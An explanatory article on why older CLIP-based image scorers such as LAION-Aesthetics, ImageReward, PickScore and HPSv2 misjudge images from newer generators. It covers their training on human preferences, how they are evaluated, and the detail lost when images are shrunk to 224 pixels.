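# Why older CLIP-based image scorers misjudge modern image generators, and the vision-language models replacing them

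## What an image scorer does and how it is tested

An image scorer is a model that takes an image, usually with the text prompt that produced it, and returns a number meant to predict how much people will like the image. Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney produce too many images for people to judge them all, so researchers collect human judgements on a sample, train a model to predict them, and use the model to score the rest. LAION-Aesthetics, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, all from 2022 and 2023, became the standard scorers. Their scores match human judgements less closely on images from newer generators than on images from their own period. The suspected causes are the small size of the image copies they take as input, the task their underlying models were trained on, the modest size of those models, and the age of their training images. Newer scorers are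 built on much larger models that process images and text together.

### What scorers are for

One use of an image scorer is to filter training data. According to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the LAION aesthetic predictor was used to help clean the data for Stable Diffusion. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) used an aesthetic predictor to keep only the top 10% of web photographs in each subject category, leaving 57,759.

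Researchers also use scorers to compare generators. Wu and colleagues run every generator on the same 3,200 prompts and publish a ranking by average score. A scorer can also pick the best of several samples from a single generator. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) made 100 images for each of 100 prompts, varying the random noise and the wording, and kept the image with the highest PickScore for each prompt. Human judges preferred it to a single plain sample in 71.4% of comparisons.

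Finally, a scorer can train a generator, in which case it is called a reward model. Most current generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) stopped Stable Diffusion 1.4 at a random point in the last quarter of its 40 steps, scored the final image predicted from that point, and adjusted the generator's weights to raise the score. Judges preferred the retrained version's images to the original's about 59% of the time.

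Ranking image generators only requires a scorer to put their average scores in the right order, while filtering, selection and training depend on accurate scores for individual images. A scorer can rank generators well but score individual images poorly, so there are two standard tests.

### From a picture to a number

Three of the four standard scorers (all but ImageReward) start from CLIP, a pair of encoders that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet.

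A CLIP-based scorer might be given a landscape photograph and the caption "a lake at dawn". CLIP's preprocessing code, in a copy on Hugging Face, shrinks the photograph until its shorter side fits the model's input size, most often 224 pixels, and then crops it to the central square. A vision transformer cuts the square into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) describes a small version of CLIP in which the patches are 32 pixels wide and form a 7 by 7 grid. PickScore and HPSv2 use a larger version with 14-pixel patches, which form a 16 by 16 grid.

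Inside the transformer, each layer mixes information between patches. What comes out at the end of the small version is one embedding, a list of 512 numbers for the whole picture. A separate text encoder turns the caption into another 512 numbers. CLIP's measure of fit is the cosine similarity of the two lists, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (|v| |c|)

Here v is the image embedding and c is the caption embedding. The value is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated, though Hessel and colleagues report that real image-caption pairs mostly fall between 0 and about 0.4.

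The encoders acquire this behaviour through contrastive training. Each training step takes a batch of N images and their N captions (32,768 in CLIP's case) and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, giving an N by N table with the true pairs on the diagonal. It then adjusts both encoders to raise each diagonal entry relative to the rest of its row and column. An image embedding therefore has to encode whatever distinguishes its caption from thousands of others, but training doesn't take into account whether people like the image.

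ImageReward uses a different base model, BLIP (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022). BLIP's text encoder has extra layers that attend to the image patches, so each word can draw on particular parts of the picture and not just on a single embedding of the whole image. Besides the contrastive task, BLIP is trained to decide whether a caption matches an image and to write captions.

A vision-language model (VLM) is a large language model that also takes images as input; Qwen2-VL is an example. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) outlines a common design in which an image encoder, often CLIP itself, turns the picture into vectors, and a trained adapter converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and text together. It has billions of parameters, while the small CLIP's image encoder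 has 86 million. Wu and colleagues also call a fine-tuned CLIP a vision-language model, but the narrower sense, which requires a full language model at the centre, distinguishes the new scorers from the old.

### Learning from preference pairs

Researchers need human judgments of images to turn an image-text model into a scorer that predicts how much people will like an image. LAION-Aesthetics learned from ratings of single images. The other three learned from preference pairs, which are two images for the same prompt with a record of which one people preferred.

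Kirstain and colleagues collected their comparisons through a web application. A user typed a prompt, received two images, and clicked the better one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the losing image with a new one, and the user chose again. Xu and colleagues paid trained annotators to rank four to nine images per prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine images without ties contains 36 pairs.

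Training then needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If one image scores 0.1 higher than another, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1)), or about 52.5%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the choice people made.

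| Score A − score B | P(A preferred to B) | Penalty if people chose A | Penalty if people chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

A score gap of 0.1 predicts nearly even odds, so the penalty is almost the same whichever image the person chose. A gap of 2 is a confident prediction, so the penalty is small if it is right and large if it is wrong. Training on several hundred thousand pairs reduces the total penalty by raising the scores of preferred images and lowering those of rejected ones. For a tie, Kirstain and colleagues set the target at 50% for each image, which pulls the two scores together.

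The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. A single score therefore means little by itself, and scores from different scorers are not on a common scale. The size of the unit is also a convention. HPSv2 multiplies the cosine similarity by 100, so a cosine difference of 0.01 equals one point.

### Two tests that can disagree

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the scorer gives the higher score to the image that people preferred. Random guessing gets 50% when ties are not allowed. On the Pick-a-Pic test, Kirstain and colleagues allow ties and award half a point when only the user or only the scorer declares one. Under that rule, random guessing reaches 56.8%, CLIP without preference training 60.8%, and PickScore 70.5%. Accuracies from this test therefore look somewhat too high when compared with those from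 tests without ties.

Model-level correlation measures agreement about whole generators. One averages the scores of each generator's images over many prompts, puts the generators in order, and compares the order with the one from human votes. The common statistic is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of generators and d is the difference between a generator's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. With five generators, swapping two neighbours in one of the orders gives 0.9.

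The two measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a scorer gives five generators average scores of 5.4, 5.3, 5.2, 5.1 and 5.0, in the same order that people clearly rank them. Scores for individual images vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1, for reasons unrelated to people's preferences. Over 3,200 prompts, each average has a standard error of 1/√3200, or about 0.02. The gaps of 0.1 between generators are much larger than that, so the scorer will almost always order the five correctly, which gives it a model-level correlation of 1.

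When the scorer compares one image from each of two neighbouring generators, it gives the better generator's image the higher score only 53% of the time. The scatter in the score difference between two single images is about 1.4, far larger than the 0.1 step between the generators. Across all ten pairings of the five generators, the figure is 56%. If people choose the better generator's image 70% of the time, the scorer's pairwise accuracy is 52%, barely better than chance, even though it ranks the generators perfectly.

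Published results show a milder form of this. Xu and colleagues report a pairwise accuracy of 65.1% for ImageReward and a model-level correlation of 1.00 over six generators. Ma and colleagues tested three scorers on a later set of generators and on pairs from the accompanying dataset. The LAION aesthetic predictor had a model-level correlation of 0.76 and a pairwise accuracy of 59.9%, ImageReward had 0.77 and 58.6%, and HPSv2 had 0.87 and 65.3%. The correlation alone would make HPSv2 look fairly reliable, even though it misjudged about a third of the pairs.

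Model-level correlation also depends heavily on which generators are compared. ImageReward's perfect correlation came from six models of very unequal quality, the best of which won 507 comparisons and the worst 74. Kirstain and colleagues tested the same scorer on 45 variants, made by running four models at different settings, and found a correlation of 0.49 with real users' choices. They correlated Elo ratings (which estimate strength from wins and losses, as in chess) rather than ranks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the drop is too large for that difference to explain. Small samples also make the correlation less reliable, and Hessel and colleagues had similar misgivings about a standard image-captioning test that has only 12 systems.

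### The ceiling set by human disagreement

People disagree about pictures, and this limits how accurate any scorer can be. Suppose 80% of people prefer image A to image B. Even a scorer that ranks A higher will disagree with the other 20%, so accuracy on that pair cannot exceed 80%. Two random people agree with each other only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A scorer that has learned the majority preference can therefore agree with individual people more often than they agree with each other.

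The same reasoning gives limits for a whole dataset. If two random people agree on a fraction a of the pairs, the highest possible accuracy against individual votes is between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. It is lowest when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and highest when votes split in the same proportion on every pair. Xu and colleagues measured 65.3% agreement between their annotators, which puts the ceiling between 65.3% and 77.7%. The comparison is rough because they measured agreement and accuracy on different sets of prompts, but ImageReward's 65.1% accuracy looks much better against this ceiling than against 100%.

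For the HPSv2 dataset, Wu and colleagues report 78.1% agreement between single annotators and 85.0% between one annotator and the average of several. The HPSv2 scorer reached 83.3% on the dataset's test set, so it had almost no room left to improve there.

PickScore also beat the human experts in the same test, by 70.5% to 68.0%. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but the experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they had to guess strangers' choices without knowing what those strangers had in mind when they typed the prompts.

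Some disagreement between raters is noise, but some reflects stable personal taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward model to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users. A scorer that returns one number per image and prompt cannot match the preferences of two users with opposite tastes. Rankings of whole generators vary less from one group of raters to another, but they still vary. Parthasarathy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between Elo ratings from their own human raters and those from a much larger public arena.

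The ceiling on a scorer's accuracy also depends on which images are compared. In Wu and colleagues' data, annotators agreed on 93.1% of pairs that set Stable Diffusion 2.0 against the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 65.2% of pairs that set it against its close relative Stable Diffusion 1.4. When all the generators are good, the pairs are harder for both people and scorers to judge, so a scorer's accuracy can fall even if nothing is wrong with the scorer. This probably explains some of the older scorers' trouble, but it cannot be the main cause of the drop in Ma and colleagues' test. Their annotators agreed more than those behind the HPSv2 dataset (76.5% on average, against 59.9%), yet HPSv2's accuracy still fell from 83.3% on the old pairs to 65.3% on the new ones.

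## LAION-Aesthetics, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2

Each of the four standard scorers builds on a pretrained image-text model of less than a billion parameters, with a short round of added training on human judgements. All four shrink the image to 224 by 224 pixels before scoring it. They differ in who made the judgements, which generators made the images, and how the model computes its score. Only LAION-Aesthetics ignores the prompt.

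### LAION-Aesthetics

LAION, the group behind the LAION-5B collection of captioned web images, built its predictor to find the attractive pictures in that collection. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes two versions, both of which predict how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Version 1 learned from 5,000 ratings. Version 2, the one in common use, learned from three datasets:

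- Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) supplied 176,000 ratings of images from early generators, including Stable Diffusion.
- LAION-Logos supplied 15,000 rated logos, which LAION collected so that the predictor could judge pictures containing text.
- Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) supplied 250,000 photographs from the photography-contest site dpchallenge.com, a possible source of the predictor's cultural bias.

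Photographs therefore outnumbered generated images in the training data.

The predictor rates an image only from its embedding, a list of 768 numbers produced by CLIP ViT-L/14. This version of CLIP has 428 million parameters, according to Keras' *CLIPImageConverter*, but that count includes the text encoder, which the predictor does not use. *openai-clip-large / preprocessor_config.json*, a copy of OpenAI's settings, specifies the usual resize to 224 pixels and central crop. CLIP's weights stay frozen during training, and the predictor learns only how to turn the embedding into a rating.

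Schuhmann tried several small networks for this last step. Some contained ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero, and these had slightly lower error on the ratings. LAION still released a linear model because, in its makers' "subjective view", it put the most appealing LAION-5B images at the top. That choice suited the job of filtering web images.

The released code looks like a deeper network than that. The version distributed with pyiqa, a library of image-quality metrics, has a component named MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) with five layers. They convert the 768 numbers to 1,024, then to 128, 64, 16 and 1. But every ReLU is commented out, so it never runs. The port in *aesthetic_scorer.py*, which links to the original repository, has the same five layers and no ReLUs either. The only other component is dropout, which sets random values to zero during training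 and does nothing during scoring.

Without ReLUs, the layers collapse into one. Let v be the embedding. The first layer multiplies it by a matrix W₁ and adds constants c₁, and the second layer does the same to the result with W₂ and c₂:

W₂(W₁v + c₁) + c₂ = (W₂W₁)v + (W₂c₁ + c₂)

The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix and the last bracket is a single set of constants, so the two layers do the work of one. Repeating the step for all five layers leaves

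score = w · v + b

where w is a list of 768 weights and b is one constant. The five layers contain 927,969 parameters, but these 769 numbers would give every image the same score. A ReLU between layers would prevent the collapse. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, which no multiple of x plus a constant can reproduce.

The code also rescales v to length 1 before the first layer, so w · v is the length of w times the cosine of the angle between w and v. This makes LAION-Aesthetics very similar to CLIP's own similarity score, with one learned direction in place of the caption. The weights are the same for every image, so each coordinate of the embedding counts as much in a portrait as in a logo. If people like a quality in one kind of picture and dislike it in another, the predictor can reflect that difference only if CLIP's embedding already separates the two cases.

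The code doesn't limit scores to the range from 1 to 10, but most web images score in a narrow band near the middle. Of the 2.37 billion LAION-5B images with English captions, about half score 4.5 or higher and a quarter score 5 or higher. Only 12 million, or 0.5%, reach 6. The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on the images scoring 5 or higher. Schuhmann doesn't report accuracy on preference pairs, so that evidence comes from later papers.

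### ImageReward

Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which images people prefer for a given prompt. They selected 10,000 varied prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion prompts and images. Annotators from a professional labelling company rated each image for its match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then ranked the images for each prompt. Written guidelines explained how to weigh these criteria when they conflicted, and inspectors checked the results. The annotation took two months and produced valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 image pairs.

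ImageReward is built on BLIP. Its weights file, *ImageReward.pt*, is 1.79 gigabytes, or about 450 million parameters at four bytes each. The released code, *ImageReward.py* (Xu, 2023), shrinks the image's shorter side to 224 pixels and crops to the central square. It also cuts the prompt off after 35 tokens (words or pieces of words), so details near the end of a long prompt don't affect the score.

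BLIP's text encoder then processes the prompt together with the image patches, and the code takes the 768 numbers at the first text position as a summary of both. A small network called a score head converts these numbers into the score. It has the same layer sizes as the LAION predictor and also lacks ReLUs, so it too computes a single weighted sum, but its inputs reflect the prompt as well as the image.

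Finally, the code subtracts 0.167 and divides by 1.033, which centres typical scores near 0. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of generators, average scores ranged from −1.24 for CogView 2 to 0.26 for Openjourney.

The model quickly overfitted during training, learning peculiarities of the training rankings that did not carry over to new ones. The researchers got the best results by freezing 70% of BLIP's transformer layers. On their test, ImageReward was 65.1% accurate, compared with 54.8% for CLIP similarity, 57.4% for LAION-Aesthetics and 57.8% for BLIP without preference training. They took the test prompts from annotators who agreed relatively well with the researchers, so the test labels were probably more consistent than the training labels.

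A second experiment helps to explain the gain of ten points over CLIP. Xu and colleagues put a score head on CLIP and trained it on the same rankings:

| Base model | Training prompts | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | none | 54.8% |
| CLIP | about 8,000 | 63.0% |
| BLIP | about 1,000 | 63.1% |
| BLIP | about 8,000 | 65.1% |

Human rankings thus account for about eight of the ten points, and the change from CLIP to BLIP accounts for the other two. BLIP matched CLIP with only an eighth as many prompts, which helps when labels are expensive. Unlike CLIP, BLIP processes text and image jointly, and it was also trained on cleaner captions. Either difference could explain its advantage, because the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

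Xu and colleagues say in their introduction that ImageReward improves on CLIP by 38.6%. That figure matches the result of a human ranking test rather than a gain in accuracy. Each scorer picked its top three images from sets of 9, 25 or 64, and people ranked the picks. ImageReward's choices won 69.3% of the comparisons with CLIP's and lost 30.7%, a difference of 38.6 points.

### PickScore

PickScore's training data came from people who were making images for themselves. Kirstain and colleagues advertised their web application on social media, required a login, and banned users who judged images implausibly fast. The version used for PickScore has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts. Its images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a modified Stable Diffusion 1.5) and early versions of Stable Diffusion XL. The application also varied the guidance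 scale, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the generator.

The base model is CLIP-H, a larger version of CLIP that LAION trained on its own images, and Keras lists it at 986 million parameters. PickScore adds no score head. It keeps CLIP's own formula and changes the encoders:

score = T × cos(text embedding, image embedding)

T is a multiplier that CLIP learns during training. The code in *Model Card for PickScore v1* prepares images with CLIP-H's standard processor. By default, *preprocess cfg* in OpenCLIP, an open-source library for CLIP models, shrinks an image's shorter side to 224 pixels.

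Kirstain and colleagues trained with the pairwise loss described earlier, but gave less weight to each example from a prompt with many examples, so that a few such prompts would not dominate. Training ran for 4,000 steps of 128 examples each, less than one pass through the data, and took under an hour on eight A100 GPUs. They did not search for better training settings.

They also tried a variant that kept part of CLIP's original task by having the model pick out the preferred image from all the images in the batch, including those for other prompts. The researchers expected this to preserve CLIP's general abilities with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy was only 65.2%, compared with 70.5% for the plain pairwise loss. Training CLIP to tell prompts apart evidently interfered with training it to predict which of two images for the same prompt a person would prefer.

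On the same test, LAION-Aesthetics scored 56.8%, the same as random guessing under the test's tie rules. ImageReward scored 61.1%, and HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2, scored 66.7%. The test has only 500 examples, so sampling error on each figure can be as large as two points. The margin of 0.142 that Kirstain and colleagues report for PickScore covers only the variation between three training runs. PickScore's lead of almost ten points over CLIP-H is unlikely to be due to sampling error, but its 2.5-point lead over human experts is much less certain.

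When PickScore and CLIP-H disagreed, PickScore often gave a higher score to the more attractive image, sometimes even when that image matched the prompt less closely. Training on users' clicks could plausibly explain this, since a user may forgive a missing detail in a beautiful picture.

### HPSv2 and MPS

HPSv2 uses the same CLIP-H model as PickScore and also scores an image by its scaled cosine similarity to the prompt. They differ mainly in their training data. The first HPS was trained on about 25,000 choices that its makers scraped from the Discord server of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues had annotators compare images, producing a dataset of 798,000 choices, according to *HPS v2* (2023).

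These images came from generators of very unequal quality, and the newest were at about the level of Stable Diffusion 2.0. HPSv2's makers released it in July 2023 and added a newer generator, version 0.9 of Stable Diffusion XL, to their benchmark the same month. So from the start, the benchmark depended on HPSv2 accurately judging images from generators absent from its training data, but its accuracy on later images turned out to be much lower.

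*hpsv2_scorer.py*, a port of HPSv2 for reinforcement learning, shrinks the longer side of an image to 224 pixels and fills the rest of the square with black. A wide picture keeps its left and right ends, which a central crop would remove, but everything in it becomes smaller. The port also leaves out the factor of 100 in HPSv2's usual output, so a score of 28 becomes 0.28.

The HPSv2 team released HPS v2.1 in February 2024, trained on what they describe as higher-quality data. It scores 84.1% on the HPSv2 test, compared with 83.3% for the original.

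MPS (Multi-dimensional Preference Score), a CLIP-based scorer from 2024, was trained to score aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality separately. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it was slightly more accurate than HPSv2 on the ImageReward and HPSv2 test sets and slightly less accurate on Pick-a-Pic.

### How far they improved on CLIP similarity

Before these scorers, researchers mostly evaluated generators with CLIP similarity or with FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which measures how closely the overall statistics of a set of generated images match those of a set of real ones. FID does not use the prompt and cannot score a single image. Kirstain and colleagues compared it with human judgements of nine generator variants and found a correlation of −0.90 with the human win rates, meaning that the variants people liked more tended to have worse FID. PickScore's correlation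 was 0.92. The guidance scale is probably the reason, since high settings produce vivid images that people like but that look less like ordinary photographs.

CLIP similarity did better than that, but still matched users' preferences only weakly. Across the 45 variants that real users had compared, Elo ratings from CLIP-H correlated at 0.31 with those from the users' choices, compared with 0.67 for HPS and 0.79 for PickScore. When each scorer picked one image from 100, human judges preferred PickScore's choice to CLIP-H's 71.3% of the time and to LAION-Aesthetics' 85.1% of the time.

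Ma and colleagues list the pairwise accuracy of all these scorers on the three older test sets, which shows how well each scorer handles data that other teams collected:

| Scorer | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPSv2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H, no preference training | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 57.4% | 56.8% | 76.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% |
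| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% |
| MPS | 67.5% | 63.1% | 83.5% |

Each of the three preference-trained scorers from 2023 beats CLIP-H on its own test set, ImageReward by 8 points, PickScore by 10 and HPSv2 by 18. The gains are usually smaller on other teams' data. ImageReward scores about the same as CLIP-H on Pick-a-Pic, and PickScore loses most of its advantage on the ImageReward test. The scorers had learned something general about what people like, but also a good deal that was specific to one group of raters and one set of generators. Kirstain and colleagues suggest model size, the amount of data and the kind of rater as possible reasons for the differences, but did not test them separately.

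A scorer's accuracy depends heavily on which image pairs it is tested on. LAION-Aesthetics, which doesn't read the prompt, reaches 76.8% on the HPSv2 test, well above CLIP-H, but does no better than chance on Pick-a-Pic. The HPSv2 pairs often set a strong generator against a weak one, so visible quality alone probably decides many of them. Pick-a-Pic's generators were closer in quality, and its users knew what they had asked for. A high score on the HPSv2 test is therefore weaker evidence that a scorer can separate two good images.

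### Why they are still in use

The older scorers are still used in 2026 for filtering, evaluation and training. LAION-Aesthetics is the default model in Ververica's *pyflink.multimodal.operators.image aesthetic score*, a data pipeline component that rescales the model's output to between 0 and 1. DiffSynth-Studio's *Image Quality Metrics* offers PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 as ready-made metrics for generated images. The reinforcement-learning project that contains *hpsv2_scorer.py* includes HPS v2.1 and LAION-Aesthetics as rewards. The scorers' training data is also still used. *Personalize at Test Time*, from October 2026, tests its method on the recorded choices of Pick-a-Pic users.

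Cost is one reason. Replicate's *aesthetic predictor*, a hosted copy of LAION-Aesthetics version 1, costs about $0.00048 per image, or $480 for a million images. Anyone who already has CLIP embeddings for a collection can score it for far less, since each image takes only 768 multiplications. A small scorer also leaves more computing power for the generator during reinforcement learning, where hundreds of thousands of generated images may each need a score.

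The scorers are also differentiable, so a program can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would change the score and use that information to adjust the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues used this to retrain Stable Diffusion 1.4. They found that the score was a poor guide to the final image during the first 15 of 40 denoising steps and became usable after about step 30, so they applied it only near the end. They also mixed in the generator's original training task to limit overfitting to the scorer.

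Xu and colleagues compared direct training with methods that use the same scorer without its gradients, counting how often people preferred each method's images to the original generator's. Direct training won about 59% of comparisons, labelling poor images as such in the training data won 55.2%, and weighting training images by their scores won 39.5%. Repeatedly retraining the generator on its own best-scoring images won 49.9% after one round and only 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues developed direct training and ran the other methods themselves, so the size of its lead calls for some caution.

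Differentiability matters less for other training methods. The code in *hpsv2_scorer.py* switches off gradient calculation because its reinforcement-learning method needs only the score. Such methods could use any scorer, so the main reasons to keep an old one are speed and familiarity.

A researcher who wants to compare a new generator with published HPSv2 results has to run HPSv2, because other scorers use different scales. Each new paper that reports HPSv2 scores adds to the results that later researchers will want to compare against, which gives them a reason to keep using HPSv2 even when a more accurate scorer is available.

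The table below compares the four scorers as they were at release. The accuracies come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the scorers.

| | LAION-Aesthetics V2 | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Base model | CLIP ViT-L/14, frozen | BLIP, 70% of transformer layers frozen | CLIP-H, fine-tuned | CLIP-H, fine-tuned |
| Parameters | 428 million, including the unused text encoder | About 450 million | 986 million | 986 million |
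| Image preparation | Shorter side to 224 pixels, central crop | Shorter side to 224 pixels, central crop | Shorter side to 224 pixels, central crop (CLIP-H default) | Longer side to 224 pixels, black padding (in the port) |
| Reads the prompt | No | Yes, up to 35 tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Training labels | 176,000 SAC ratings, plus ratings of 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs | 136,892 pairs from rankings, including the test prompts | 583,747 choices and ties | 798,000 choices |
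| Source of images | Early generators, logos, photographs | Stable Diffusion, through DiffusionDB | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, early Stable Diffusion XL | Generators up to about the level of Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
| Who judged | People rating single images | Trained annotators | Users of a web application | Annotators |
| Loss | Squared error on ratings | Pairwise | Pairwise, with ties | Pairwise |
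| Output | Roughly 1 to 10, no fixed limits | Centred near 0, no fixed limits | Cosine similarity times a learned multiplier | Cosine similarity times 100 |
| Accuracy on its own test | None reported | 65.1% | 70.5%, where chance is 56.8% | 83.3% |

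## What a 224-pixel input removes from an image

The four standard scorers all work from a 224 by 224 pixel copy of the image. Early versions of Stable Diffusion made 512-pixel images, so the copy kept about a fifth of the pixels. Current generators commonly make images of 1,024 pixels or more on a side, so the copy keeps less than a twentieth. The scorers may have trouble with newer generators because the improvements lie in the detail that shrinking removes, but the evidence that this accounts for most of the trouble is weak.

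### How much survives the shrinking

A 1024 by 1024 image has 1,048,576 pixels, and its 224 by 224 copy has 50,176, or 4.8% as many. Doubling the original's width and height cuts that share to a quarter.

LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore and HPSv2 read the copy as 256 patches. In a 1024-pixel original, each patch covers an area of 64 by 64 pixels.

The finest pattern that survives follows from counting stripes. Suppose the image contains alternating light and dark vertical stripes. The copy needs at least one pixel for each light stripe and one for each dark stripe, so its 224 columns can hold at most 112 pairs. If the original is W pixels wide, the shortest repeat that can survive is

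p = W / 112

For a 1024-pixel image, p is 9.1 pixels.

| Original image | Pixels kept | Area covered by one patch | Shortest repeat that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 by 512 | 19.1% | 32 by 32 pixels | 4.6 pixels |
| 1024 by 1024 | 4.8% | 64 by 64 pixels | 9.1 pixels |
| 2048 by 2048 | 1.2% | 128 by 128 pixels | 18.3 pixels |
| 4096 by 4096 | 0.3% | 256 by 256 pixels | 36.6 pixels |

The resizing code determines what happens to finer patterns. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels in a 1024-pixel image form 128 pairs, too many for the 224-pixel copy. Code that averages neighbouring pixels turns them into nearly flat grey, while code that picks out pixels at regular intervals produces a false pattern of 224 − 128 = 96 pairs.

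Resizing an image to 224 pixels wide removes detail finer than 1/112 of its width, however large the original is. If a generator makes the same picture at 1,024 and at 4,096 pixels, the two copies will be almost identical after resizing, so the larger one is no harder to score. Resizing makes the scorer misjudge images only if people care about differences smaller than that limit.

Detail that survives the resize can still be lost when the encoder condenses the smaller image's 150,528 colour values (224 × 224 × 3) into an embedding, which for LAION-Aesthetics has only 768 numbers.

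### Cropping and padding

Square images lose only detail, but wide and tall ones can also lose whole regions. The central crop in LAION-Aesthetics, ImageReward and (by default) PickScore removes 420 pixels from both the left and the right of a 1920 by 1080 image, or 44% of its width in total. A 1080 by 1920 image loses 22% of its height at the top and another 22% at the bottom, which in a portrait may include part of the head.

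Cropping can distort a score in two ways. It may remove something the prompt asks for, such as a heron at the far left of a lake, which makes the image look like a poor match. It also changes the composition, so a subject placed off-centre on purpose may end up against the edge of the frame.

The HPSv2 port pads the image instead of cropping it, which keeps the edges but shrinks the 1920 by 1080 picture to 224 by 126 pixels, 1.4% of the original pixel count. Each pixel of the copy then covers an area 8.6 original pixels wide, compared with 4.8 in the cropped version, so the padded copy has only a little over half the sharpness of the cropped one.

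### Skin, lettering, faces and fingers

The limit affects some familiar faults of generated images much more than others. The sizes below are examples for a 1024-pixel square image.

| Detail | Size in the original | Size in the copy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin pores in a close portrait | About 3 pixels apart | Less than 1 pixel apart | An even tone |
| Capital letters on a shop sign | 20 pixels tall | 4.4 pixels tall | Marks that suggest writing |
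| A face in a crowd | 40 pixels wide | 8.8 pixels wide | A pale shape with darker spots |
| Four fingers of a nearby hand | 80 pixels across | 17.5 pixels across | Separate fingers |
| Four fingers of a distant hand | 32 pixels across | 7 pixels across | One merged shape |

The first row assumes a face 150 millimetres wide that fills half the image. Each millimetre of skin takes up 3.4 pixels before the image is resized. Resizing to 224 pixels removes any texture that repeats more often than every 2.7 millimetres, so realistic and waxy skin can end up looking the same.

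The common dot-matrix alphabet uses seven rows of dots for a capital letter, so a letter must be 32 pixels tall in the original to keep seven rows in the 224-pixel copy. A scorer can thus detect a misspelled headline but not misspelled small print. After resizing, the 40-pixel face could fit inside a single patch, with each eye about two pixels wide.

Low resolution explains only some of the mistakes scorers make about fingers. A sixth finger on a large hand in the foreground is still clearly visible in the 224-pixel copy, so resolution doesn't explain why a scorer would overlook it.

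### The argument from resolution

To explain why the older scorers do worse on newer generators, the resolution argument needs three premises:

1. Newer generators differ mainly in fine detail.
2. A scorer with a 224-pixel input cannot register that detail.
3. People's preferences depend on it.

Premise 2 is the best supported, since no later processing can recover a pattern that the resize has removed. But the scorer may still rank the images correctly. A generator that renders skin well may also handle light and composition well, and the scorer could give the right image a higher score for those qualities, which survive in the resized copy. The argument works only if fine detail varies independently of everything that survives the resize.

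### Whether newer generators differ mainly in detail

Some of the progress in image generation is visible at low resolution. For example, a 224-pixel copy is usually enough to show whether a cup stands to the left of a plate. In *Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions*, Han, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran four generators on GenAI-Bench, a set of prompts from professional designers that tests complex scenes. With standard settings, Qwen-Image, the newest of the four, scored 83.3 on spatial relations, while Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 scored between 77.5 and 79.7. On prompts that involve comparisons, Qwen-Image scored 80.2 and the others scored between 73.0 and 74.1.

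Shrinking an image to 224 pixels also preserves its colour and layout. Averaging neighbouring pixels leaves a region's average colour unchanged, and any shape wider than a few percent of the image's width stays recognisable.

CLIP's embeddings also seem to depend more on these coarse features than on fine ones. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) compared paintings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington with AI-generated paintings from many generators, including recent ones such as Midjourney 7 and FLUX.2. When Asperti plotted the embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most, the human and AI paintings fell into largely separate groups, although nobody had trained the encoder to tell them apart.

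Asperti then shrank each image, enlarged it again to the 336 pixels that this version of CLIP takes, and computed a new embedding. After shrinking to 112 pixels, the two groups were still largely separate. They overlapped more at 48 pixels and were mostly mixed at 24. A 112-pixel copy can hold only 56 pairs of stripes, half as many as the 224-pixel copies the older scorers use, so whatever separates the groups is coarse enough for those scorers to detect.

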